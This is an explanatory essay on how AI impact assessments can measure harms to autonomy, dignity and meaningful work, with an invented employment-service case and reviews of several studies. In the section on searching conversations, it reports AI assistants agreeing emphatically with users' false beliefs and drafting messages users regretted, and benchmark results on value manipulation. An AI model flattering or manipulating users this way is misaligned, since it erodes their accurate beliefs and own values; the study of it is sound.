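# Measuring harms to autonomy, dignity and meaningful work in AI impact assessment

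## What AI risk assessments count and what they leave out

An impact assessment is a structured attempt to predict and judge a system's effects on people, usually before anyone uses it. The practice is older than AI. Regulators ask developers what a pipeline will do to rivers and soil, municipalities estimate how a new housing estate will affect their budgets, and companies commission studies of how their operations affect human rights. Governments, companies and researchers have since adapted the practice to software that makes or supports decisions. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* (Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab, 2024) cites a review of 38 methods for assessing AI, which found little coherence in their procedures or the issues they address.

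Some losses don't fit well into any of these methods. People lose autonomy when they can no longer govern their lives by their own beliefs, values and choices. Treating people in ways that don't respect their equal worth harms their dignity. Workers lose meaningful work when a job stops giving them good reason, beyond the pay, to find it worth doing. An AI system that advises, sorts or replaces people could cause all three harms across a country without killing anyone, and could also save money.

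### Risk and its convenient units

The European Union's 2024 AI Act uses a definition of risk from engineering. *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The usual way to combine the two is to multiply them. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills ten people gives 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 expected deaths, the same as a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident that kills one.

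This arithmetic works only if severity is measured on a particular kind of scale. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished four kinds by what can be done with the numbers. A nominal scale only names things, as the numbers on football shirts do. An ordinal scale puts things in order. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, like temperature in Celsius. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful. The most familiar ratio scale is counting, for which Stevens's examples are eggs, pennies and apples. Deaths and money are also counts, so an assessor can add the deaths at one factory to those at another, and compare a road scheme with a vaccine.

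An assessor can even add deaths to financial losses by giving each death a dollar value. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) provides one. The version in force since March 2026 sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department defines this value as the extra cost people would bear for safety improvements that together lower the expected number of deaths by one, so it is not the value of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their own risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million and could expect one fewer death.

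Severity scales that use numbers tend to count deaths, injuries or economic losses. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* lets assessors use severity bands in words, from minor to catastrophic, or in figures, such as one to ten fatalities and weighted injuries. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for standardised severity scales for AI and gives loss of life, property damage and economic disruption as examples. Some rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, also set their thresholds as a number of deaths or a dollar amount.

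Some lists of AI risks include harms to autonomy, dignity and work. The AI Act covers harm to fundamental rights, such as the right to human dignity, and its definition of a "serious incident" includes breaches of fundamental-rights obligations as well as death, property damage and disrupted infrastructure. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for ranking AI risks, lists loss of autonomy or agency, loss of dignity, job losses and worse public services. These lists lack a way to measure how large such harms are. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, find no specific method for calculating risk in the official documents, from the Commission's original impact assessment to its recent guidelines. They think measuring risk is compatible with protecting rights, provided severity takes priority. But the Act lets providers of some systems avoid the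 high-risk category by arguing that their system doesn't belong there. A provider who also chooses how to measure risk can choose a lenient method, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking".

Developers do not fill the gap either. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It looked for seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Developers' own reporting was sparse, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. The study excluded effects on trust, inequality and labour in society at large because these depend on where and how a model is deployed. That is a fair reason, but it leaves the relevant knowledge divided, since developers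 often do not know the setting in which their model will be used and the organisations that deploy it may know little about the model.

### Constructs, proxies and scales

A person's autonomy cannot be observed directly. The same is true of many things that governments measure every year, and social scientists have a vocabulary for the problem.

A construct is the thing one wants to measure, such as how well a teacher teaches, which no instrument registers directly. A proxy is an observable quantity that stands in for the construct, as when a researcher uses income to measure social and economic position. Validity is the degree to which the measure tracks the construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives a medical example. American health programmes used expected care costs to identify the patients with the greatest care needs. Black patients had incurred different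 costs from white patients with the same past needs, because they had different access to care. In one such model, only 18 percent of the patients selected for extra help were Black. The cost data could have been accurate and the measure would still have failed. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity comes in degrees, so it is useful to ask how well a proxy tracks the construct, and for which people.

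Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that an "impact" is a proxy for a harm, even before anyone picks an indicator. For example, an environmental assessor estimates the level of pollutants in a river and compares it with the level expected without the project. The assessor does not measure the harms themselves, which are illness, spoiled crops and people's lost enjoyment of the river. The comparison also depends on a scenario nobody will observe, in which the project never happened. Metcalf and colleagues do not conclude that assessors should stop measuring, but they want the impact to stay as close as possible to the harm and affected people to have a say in how assessors construct it.

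An ordinal scale gives an order but no distances. In a race, the winner may beat the runner-up by a hundredth of a second and the runner-up may beat the third by a minute, but the places are still 1, 2 and 3. Ratings such as "low, medium, high" work the same way, yet assessors often replace the words with numbers and then multiply severity by likelihood. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) retells a case where this goes badly wrong. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, while another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency, but the one-ounce spill would count as negligible in severity. The first leak is therefore rated a medium risk and the second a high one, even though the first loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the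 second.

Krisper would replace such matrices with estimates of real quantities and their uncertainty. This is clearly right for fuel, which can be weighed, but harder to do for humiliation, where a rating in words may be all the assessor has. Stevens was more lenient, conceding that averaging ranks often leads to useful results. But the average is wrong to the extent that the steps between ranks are unequal in size, and nobody knows how unequal they are for humiliation.

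Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that debate over what a concept means should come before debate over how to measure it. Stating the definition explicitly lets people without technical training dispute it, which they mostly cannot do when it is implicit in a scoring rule. Assessors also have to check a measure again whenever they use it for a new purpose or population, because it may not be valid there.

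### Three meanings of "societal-scale"

A societal-scale harm affects very many people, or damages an institution or condition they share, even where each person's loss is small. This definition covers harms that need quite different measurements. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021), a legal analysis of AI in the European Union, distinguishes three kinds of harm using the example of a biased facial recognition system. When the system leads to discrimination against one person of colour, that person suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across everyone affected. Societal harm is a setback to an interest shared by society as a whole, including people the system never scans. In this example, it is the interest in living in a society that treats its members equally.

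*A small loss to many people* is collective harm in Smuha's sense. Suppose a clumsy online form wastes half an hour for each of one million people. The total is 500,000 hours, or about 286 years of full-time work at 1,750 hours a year. Yet each person's loss is too small to be worth challenging, which Smuha calls the threshold problem. An assessor who rates severity per person will also repeat the mistake with the leaking fuel. Lost hours can at least be added up. If each of the million instead received a decision without reasons, the assessor could still count the people affected, but the size of each loss would be less clear.

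*Damage to a shared institution* cannot be found by adding up individual losses. Smuha describes public officials who use AI to help make decisions. They may lack the knowledge to judge the system's output, and when they face large backlogs, a thorough review only slows them down. They remain formally accountable for decisions they no longer properly examine. This weakens the rule of law, which also protects people who never deal with that office.

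*A change in social conditions that wrongs no identifiable person* is harder still. An occupation might disappear over twenty years through retirements and voluntary moves. Nobody would lose a job against their will, but young people who would have flourished in that occupation would never get the chance, and no one could say who they are. Smuha's account captures part of this because it includes harms that appear late, build up from many separate uses and have no single author. But Smuha defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and it is unclear that anybody acted wrongfully here. To record the change, an assessor has to treat it as a loss first and leave open whether it is also a wrong.

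Smuha accepts that interests such as the rule of law are harder to monitor than oil spills, and suggests breaking them down into concrete elements, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index. This is a workable start, but each element is itself a proxy, and someone has to show that it is valid.

### An employment service as a test case

The following case is invented, and so are its figures. A public employment service has one million jobseekers a year and 5,000 caseworkers, or 200 jobseekers for each caseworker. It decides which training, vacancies and job-search duties each person gets. The service is considering three designs:

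- **Design A:** an AI built on a general-purpose model decides alone.
- **Design B:** the same AI drafts each decision and a caseworker decides.
- **Design C:** caseworkers decide without AI.

Krisper mentions a real example, a scheme that Austria's employment service introduced in 2018 to score people's chances of finding work from factors such as age, gender, disability and education. Its designers derived the weights from historical data, and women scored lower than men. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act would require some organisations to assess the effect of such a system on fundamental rights before using it.

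An assessor who counts only deaths and money would fill in something like this:

| | Deaths | Money | Outside the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Design A** | Probably none that anyone could attribute | Caseworkers' pay saved, cost of the AI, benefits wrongly refused, changes in jobseekers' earnings | Whether jobseekers can still steer their own search, whether anyone hears them, what the caseworkers' work was worth to them |
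| **Design B** | Probably none | Pay largely as in C, cost of the AI, time saved per case | Whether the caseworker still decides or only signs |
| **Design C** | The baseline | The baseline | How rushed or disrespectful caseworkers already are |

Design A does well on such a count. If a caseworker costs $50,000 a year, replacing all 5,000 saves $250 million a year. At $14.2 million per statistical life, and leaving every other entry aside, that saving would outweigh 17 additional deaths a year. Most of the $250 million is also income that the caseworkers lose until they find other jobs, so an assessor who looks only at the service's own budget counts the saving but not the lost income. An assessment that counts both still leaves out what happens to the jobseeker who has been a welder for thirty years, is told to retrain as a carer and has no one to argue with.

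Design B poses a subtler problem because the accounts record two very different reviews as human decisions. One caseworker reads the file, rejects the draft and writes a new decision, while another approves the draft after ten seconds. The second review looks better in the accounts because it took less paid time. Design C can also involve harm, since a tired official can humiliate a jobseeker without any software. The fair comparison is therefore with what caseworkers do now on an ordinary day.

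How much measurement would fix this depends on who is asking. For a minister choosing between B and C at similar cost, an ordinal scale can be enough to show which leaves people worse off. A finance ministry that asks whether $250 million a year is worth what jobseekers and caseworkers lose under design A needs the losses and the money in a common unit, or some other defensible way to weigh them. A court or regulator may ask only whether design A causes losses that no saving could justify, which requires a threshold but no adding up of losses. The question for autonomy, dignity and meaningful work is therefore which losses can be measured, on what kind of scale, and for what decision.

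## Autonomy: what it is and how its loss has been measured

The employment service could reduce people's autonomy, their ability to govern their own lives, in different ways. It could send a welder on a care course they would never have picked, give a jobseeker false information about local wages, or give advice so confidently that people stop asking themselves what they want. An assessor needs to know which of these losses to look for, because an instrument that detects one can miss the others.

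### Three components

Philosophers disagree about what autonomy requires, but three components come up again and again.

An autonomous person has values of their own, even though everyone takes values from parents, friends and books. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) compares two drug addicts, one who hates the craving and one who is glad to have it. On this view, a desire is the person's own if, on reflection, they want to be moved by it. But a skilful manipulator could produce the approval along with the desire, so later philosophers, such as John Christman, also ask how the desire came about and whether the person would reject it on learning its history.

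Autonomy also requires *competence to judge*, which is the ability to understand a situation, weigh reasons and act on the result. Illness or exhaustion can weaken this ability, and false information can defeat it. Someone who accepts a job because of a salary that an adviser made up may reason well, but from a false premise.

Finally, a person needs *an adequate range of options*. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz imagined someone trapped in a pit with enough food to survive, who can decide when to eat and sleep but almost nothing else. Raz argued that the variety of options matters more than their number. For example, twenty vacancies for the same warehouse job give a jobseeker little more control over their life than one.

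### Agency, freedom and deference

An assessor who treats "agency" or "freedom" as a synonym for autonomy, as people often do, will measure the wrong thing. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately by acting in one's environment. A cult recruit who raises a great deal of money for the cult has plenty of agency in this sense, but little autonomy if the cult manipulated the recruit into its values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, and does not count people as empowered when the values they act on, however effectively, come from coercion or manipulation.

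Freedom, in its most common sense, is the absence of obstacles. If an adviser deceives someone about every employer in town, that person is still free to apply to all of them. A prisoner has very little freedom but may keep a clear head and firm values. Sharma and colleagues deliberately set external constraints aside and ask whether a person is empowered within a given situation, whether that person is a prisoner or a millionaire. This is sensible for researchers who see only the transcript of a conversation, but it leaves out the third component of autonomy, so their method can't detect that somebody's options have narrowed.

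It is harder to say whether deferring to an expert reduces a person's autonomy, because the person chooses to defer. Deference seems compatible with autonomy when the person has good reason to trust the expert, can withdraw that trust, and still sets the aims that the expert serves.

Suppose a patient wants to live long enough to see a grandchild grow up and lets a cardiologist choose the drug. The patient loses no autonomy, because their own values guide the treatment and they can get a second opinion. They would lose some if the cardiologist decided, without asking, that a longer life matters more than a comfortable one, because that judgment was the patient's to make. Sharma and colleagues, using a similar example, argue that a doctor's control over prescriptions, and over what the patient understands, creates a *potential* for disempowerment, and that medical ethics exists partly to keep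 it from becoming real. A measure that only counted how often people follow expert advice would classify good medical care as harm.

A driver who can no longer navigate without GPS has lost a skill, but can still decide where to go and now gets there more reliably. Sharma and colleagues say something similar about people who once navigated by the stars. In their framework, losing a skill is disempowering only if the skill was integral to seeing the world accurately, sensing what matters or acting on one's values. One could reasonably object by drawing on Philip Pettit, who argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could interfere at any time. A driver who depends on one company's maps is likewise exposed to whatever that company decides. That exposure is small, since there are rival maps and road signs. It would be larger for someone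 who could no longer judge a job offer without an AI made by the firm that advertises the jobs. People disagree about whether to count the exposure itself as a loss or only the harm if it comes, and the measures below mostly count neither.

A contented user might let an AI write every personal message. If the user reads the drafts, changes what sounds wrong and throws some away, the AI is like a good secretary. If the user sends them unread, the user's friendships may slowly come to reflect someone else's idea of what to say. Contentment doesn't show which is happening, because the user may be happy with the arrangement or may have stopped noticing what it replaced. This is a form of the problem of adaptive preferences, which a later section discusses. An assessor would need to know whether the user could spot a message they didn't mean and whether they could still write one without the AI.

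### Asking people and watching what they pay

The most direct way to measure autonomy is to ask people about their own. Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness. A common questionnaire, the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale, measures these needs with 24 statements. Respondents rate each from 1 ("not true at all") to 5 ("completely true"), and researchers average the ratings. Of the eight statements about autonomy, four measure satisfaction (for example, whether respondents' decisions reflect what they really want) and four measure frustration (for example, whether they feel forced to do things they wouldn't choose). Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2015) tested the scale on students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States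 and found that the same structure of needs fitted all four groups.

Such a questionnaire is cheap, and an assessor can use it before and after a new system arrives. It also gives the right result for the patient, because someone who willingly trusts a doctor won't report feeling forced. It measures the *feeling* that one's choices are one's own, which is evidence about the values component. But a successful manipulator leaves that feeling intact, so the contented user would score highly in both versions of the case. The theory's "competence" need doesn't help here, because it means feeling effective, and people can feel effective while being wrong. The section on capability measures examines ICECAP-A, another questionnaire with an item on autonomy.

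Economists prefer to observe what people give up to keep control over decisions. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) studied whether people value making a decision for its own sake, apart from any better result they expect from it. This motive is difficult to isolate because a manager who refuses to delegate may just think that the subordinate will do a worse job.

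Their experiment solved this in two steps. One participant, the principal, had the right to choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it. More effort raised the chance of success, but whoever made the decision paid for the effort. The principal could keep this right or delegate it to another participant, and had to state the minimum effort they would require from that participant in order to delegate. At that level of effort, the principal was indifferent between two gambles, one with control and one without.

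In the second step, the same principals put a price on both gambles as plain lotteries, with no decision attached. Someone who cared only about results would price them equally. On average, the principals valued the lottery from delegating about 17 percent more than the one from keeping control. In effect, they turned down a gamble worth 117 to keep one worth 100, and the difference is what they gave up to make the decision themselves. Overconfidence can't easily explain this, because the chances of success were explicit in both steps.

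Unlike the questionnaire, this method gives a result in money, which is a ratio scale. It measures how much people value making a decision themselves, which belongs to the options component. But an assessor can't apply the 17 percent to a jobseeker's career, because the participants made small, artificial decisions with a stranger. What people will pay to keep control of a real decision also depends on what they can afford, so a poor jobseeker may accept a small payment to give up a choice that matters to them.

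### Searching conversations for signs of lost autonomy

Sharma and colleagues instead looked for loss of autonomy in conversations between people and an AI. They analysed 1,499,397 randomly sampled consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Several of the researchers, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic.

Their framework treats people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could tell them that the forest is scrubland. It could press them into thinking that economic needs should always come first. Or it could draft a public comment for them that doesn't say what they believe. A transcript rarely reveals a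 person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to such distortions whether or not they do. They distinguished three kinds:

- **Reality distortion potential:** the AI could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.
- **Value judgment distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgments to the AI, for example by asking it whether they are a good person.
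- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions or actions in which values matter, such as what to write to a partner.

False beliefs undermine competence to judge, while delegated value judgments and actions bear on whether a person lives by their own values.

The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors" that are not harms in themselves. *Authority projection* means treating the AI as a superior whose judgments are final. *Attachment* is a strong emotional bond with the AI, and *reliance and dependency* means needing it to get through the day. *Vulnerability* covers crises, isolation and similar distress.

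The analysis had four stages. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with no plausible relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which users had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, 7.35 percent of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on all seven scales. Where it rated the potential moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the distortion had occurred, such as a user's regret or an action based on a false belief. The model then summarised what the user and the AI had done. Finally, software grouped similar summaries so that the researchers could describe patterns without reading private conversations.

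Severe ratings were rare. The table gives the rates, with the approximate number of conversations each implies in the sample.

| What the model flagged | Share of conversations | Number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Actualized reality distortion | 0.048% | 720 |
| Actualized action distortion | 0.018% | 270 |
| Severe vulnerability | about 1 in 300 | 5,000 |

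Sharma and colleagues estimate that if an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would involve severe reality distortion potential. Severe value judgment and action distortion potential were less common, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The model classified no conversation as involving actualized value judgment distortion.

Disempowerment potential varied widely with the subject of the conversation. Counting both moderate and severe ratings, about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had some, as did about 5 percent of those on health and on society and culture. For software development, which made up about 40 percent of all conversations, the figure was below 1 percent. An overall average therefore reflects how many people use Claude to write code more than it reflects the risk to someone who asks for advice on a divorce.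 Both potential and actualized distortion were generally more common where the amplifying factors were more severe, though this doesn't show that those factors caused it.

In the summaries of the most common form of reality distortion, users looked for confirmation of a belief, the AI agreed emphatically, and users then built on the answer. Outright invention by the AI was rare. Some users came to believe elaborate conspiracies and ended relationships as a result. Most of them expressed no regret. Others sent a partner or relative messages that the AI had written and regretted it at once, saying that the words weren't really theirs. The contented user from the test case would leave no such evidence, which is one reason Sharma and colleagues consider their rates of actualized distortion a lower bound.

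### Why rare events are hard to count

A lower bound requires that few of the flags are false alarms, which is hard to achieve for rare events. Suppose that an assessor screens one million conversations and that a harm occurs in 0.05 percent of them, or 500. The assessor uses a very good hypothetical classifier. Its *sensitivity* is 90 percent, meaning that it flags 90 percent of the harmful conversations, and its *specificity* is 99.95 percent, meaning that it passes 99.95 percent of the harmless ones.

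| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 450 | 500 | 950 |
| **Not flagged** | 50 | 999,000 | 999,050 |
| **Total** | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 450 of the 950 flags, or 47 percent, are correct. The classifier wrongly flags just one harmless conversation in 2,000, but there are almost 2,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The share of conversations flagged, 0.095 percent, is nearly double the share that are actually harmful. If specificity were 99.5 percent, there would be about 5,000 false alarms, and only 8 percent of flags would be correct.

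An assessor who knows both error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.00095 + 0.9995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9995 − 1) = 0.0005, which is the right answer. But the result depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 99.905 percent instead of 99.95 percent, a million conversations with no harm in them would produce the same 950 flags on average.

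Sharma and colleagues' first stage reduces false alarms, because a conversation that the small model discards can't be wrongly rated severe later. Of the 110,233 conversations that remained, 1,140 were rated severe for reality distortion. If the larger model wrongly gave that rating to 1 in 100 of the remaining conversations, false alarms would account for nearly all 1,140. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, since the summaries describe striking and consistent patterns. The patterns are good evidence that such conversations happen, but much weaker evidence of how many there are.

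The published validation can't settle the matter. One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating in 260 cases (74.29 percent) and was within one severity level in 337 (96.29 percent). Under the second measure, confusing "moderate" with "severe" counts as agreement, yet the headline rate depends on that boundary. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that isn't severe. If the published rate is roughly right, that model would score above 99.9 percent on reality distortion in ordinary traffic without finding any severe cases.

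The sample was also too small, and it was unrepresentative by design. The researchers drew it from conversations that users had rated and added extra ones that looked severe, since a random 50 would probably have contained none. This is a sensible way to test whether the model recognises severe cases, but it provides little information about false alarms in ordinary traffic. As a rough statistical rule, if a test produces no false alarms in *n* harmless cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, which is 6 percent for 50 cases. Showing that the rate is below 0.05 percent would take about 6,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

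For actualized distortion, the researchers adjusted the instructions until the model's answers agreed with their own judgment on a handful of real examples. They argue that if the classifier were prone to false alarms, they would have seen many while searching for those examples. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't give an error rate. The interval they report for actualized reality distortion, 0.045 to 0.052 percent, reflects only sampling error. The uncertainty from misclassification could be much larger. The first stage also misses some cases. In a separate check on 5,000 user-rated conversations, it discarded about 12 percent of those that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their results as precise estimates.

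False alarms are easy to correct where people are allowed to read the conversations. At ten minutes each, checking the 950 flags in the example would take about 160 hours. Finding the 50 cases the classifier missed is much harder. They are spread among 999,050 unflagged conversations, so a reader would have to go through about 20,000 to find one.

### More flags over time, and happier users

Comparisons between groups of conversations can still be valid when some conversations are misclassified, as long as the errors affect both groups equally. Sharma and colleagues made two such comparisons, using more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down.

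The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. People talked more about risky subjects such as relationships, which explains part of the rise, but the share also rose within those subjects. The increase came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it unfolded over months, so the releases can't fully explain it. Users may have become more open about their troubles, or different people may have started to give feedback. Better models may also have given users fewer technical failures to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the feedback. The data can't separate these explanations.

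In the other comparison, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of each of the three kinds. Approval was also above average where there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief. It was well below average for actualized value judgment and action distortion, where the signs often include regret. If these results are right, satisfaction ratings are a poor proxy for autonomy and could even be higher where autonomy is lower. A company that trained its model to please users in the short term might then reward behaviour that undermines their autonomy.

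However, some of the extra approval may come from how Sharma and colleagues defined the category. They instruct the classifier to look for an AI that flatters or agrees too readily, and generally to give a lower rating when the user pushes back. Users will tend to like conversations in which the AI agrees with them and they don't object. Sharma and colleagues also caution that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

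They also tested whether training rewards disempowering answers. AI companies often train assistants with a *preference model*, a second model that scores answers roughly as people would. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had a standard preference model choose among them. Its choices were about as disempowering as the average answer, so the training signal didn't strongly encourage or discourage disempowerment.

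The classifier's definition of autonomy also deserves scrutiny. One researcher's answers to a series of examples set the boundaries between severity levels, and Claude models rated the conversations between people and Claude. If the models share a blind spot, for instance about when agreement becomes flattery, the ratings won't reveal it. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts, so other companies can apply the same scales to their own assistants and outsiders can dispute the definitions, but only Anthropic can repeat the study on the same conversations.

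### Scoring the model's behaviour

Sturgeon and colleagues avoid the problem of rare events by testing the AI on questions written for the purpose. HumanAgencyBench consists of 3,000 simulated user queries, which language models wrote and checked. Each query tests one of six behaviours:

- **Ask Clarifying Questions** when a request lacks crucial information.
- **Avoid Value Manipulation**, tested with users who hold a very unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, and must trade it off against something conventional like money.
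- **Correct Misinformation** that the user includes in passing.
- **Defer Important Decisions**, such as whether to quit a job, back to the user.
- **Encourage Learning** instead of handing over the answer.
- **Maintain Social Boundaries** when a user proposes, for example, a romantic relationship.

A language model scores each response by starting at 10 and deducting points for listed faults. In one example, a student asks for help understanding a statistical result without being told the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked guiding questions and scored 10. The older Claude 3 Haiku explained everything and lost 7 points for giving the solution, 5 for requiring no thought from the student, 4 for asking no questions and 2 for offering no direction for further learning. These deductions total 18, but scores can't fall below zero, so a response with only 10 points of faults would get the same score.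 The scores are therefore best read as a ranking that doesn't distinguish among the worst responses.

Sturgeon and colleagues found that support for human agency was low to moderate across 25 models and varied considerably by developer and behaviour. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. An average would obscure that low score, which matters because steering people away from their own values is arguably the most direct threat to autonomy among the behaviours tested. More capable models did not consistently do better. The researchers compared the scores given by four language models with each other and, for some responses, with the judgments of 468 people. They advise against using the benchmark to rank models or treating its score as something to maximise.

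Of the three components, Avoid Value Manipulation concerns values, while Correct Misinformation and Encourage Learning concern competence. Defer Important Decisions concerns both, since it tests whether the decision remains the user's. No test measures whether people have adequate options outside the conversation. Some of the tested behaviours are also debatable signs of autonomy. An experienced user may prefer a good guess to a clarifying question, and an adult who knowingly wants an AI companion may find the model's refusal paternalistic. The same difficulty applies to Defer Important Decisions, as the example of the patient who trusts a doctor shows. That test is based on the assumption that today's models shouldn't make consequential decisions in a single brief exchange. The assumption may become less justified as models improve, and the benchmark would then have to change.

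The larger limitation is that a benchmark measures how a model behaves towards simulated people. A high score makes harm to real users less likely, but how much less depends on who those users are and what they do with the model's answers. Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomised trials to study the effects on real users.

### Testing what people can still do alone

Medical researchers can measure competence itself by taking the AI away and seeing how people perform. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen during a bowel examination. After the introduction, doctors used the AI in some examinations and not in others, depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the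 three months before the introduction and the three months after. It measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Before AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 percent. After it was introduced, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies done without it, or 22.4 percent. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the later period, the detection rate with AI was 25.3 percent, so researchers who studied only that period would have concluded that AI improved detection, although the rate had been higher before AI was introduced.

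Busier doctors or different patients could explain part of the decline. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, largely because Poland suspended a screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The falls were also largest at the two centres with the highest starting rates, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues suggest that the apparent loss may be "skill reallocation". Doctors who trust the AI to spot polyps may give more attention to inspecting the whole bowel and deciding what to do about what they find. They consider this unsafe when hospitals don't preserve the skills people need if the AI fails or misleads them. Replying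 to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for proper trials.

A prospective trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before AI and 27.2 percent after its removal, a difference well within chance. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while they had the AI. Their rate was 36.3 percent after its removal, but their patients had also changed, and after adjustment there was no clear difference from their rate before AI.

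The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The studies also counted different things, and the Norwegian study could have missed a small decline, since three of its seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling only in the Polish study. For now, it is reasonable to think that regular use of AI can weaken unaided performance, but there is too little evidence to estimate by how much in general.

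Both studies measure a professional skill, not a person's control over their own life. If the AI never failed, these doctors might be like the driver with GPS. But the skill matters for autonomy when people need it to judge whether to follow the AI, as a doctor does when the AI highlights healthy tissue.

### Measuring the employment service

The caseworkers in design B, who decide from an AI's draft, need the same kind of skill. The service could test it by having them check 1,000 files with known errors, without the AI, before the launch and again a year later. If they found 70 percent of the errors at first and 64 percent later, chance alone would rarely produce such a difference with that many files. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately, so the service should also slip some faulty drafts into normal work and count how many the caseworkers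 reject. The Polish study also suggests keeping some offices on design C throughout, because otherwise a rise in unemployment could overload caseworkers and look like an effect of the AI.

The service could use the questionnaire for jobseekers. If it assigned them at random to the three designs and surveyed 2,000 people in each, it could detect an average difference of about 0.1 points on the five-point scale, assuming answers vary as much as they usually do. Suppose the averages are 3.1 for design C, 3.0 for design B and 2.8 for design A. That ordering would help the minister choose between B and C. But it would be a mistake to multiply the 0.3-point gap between A and C by a million jobseekers and report a loss of 300,000 points, because nobody has shown that the scale's steps are equal or what a point is worth.

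Sharma and colleagues' classifier would also miss the loss of autonomy under design A. It looks for distorted beliefs and for users who hand judgments and decisions to the AI, but under design A jobseekers never had the decision to hand over. An accurate and polite conversation in which the AI tells the welder about a compulsory care course could score "none" on all three scales. To find this loss, the assessor has to check the rules of the service to see which decisions jobseekers can refuse or change, how different the alternatives are, and whether they lose their benefits if they refuse.

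## Dignity: whether it can be measured or priced

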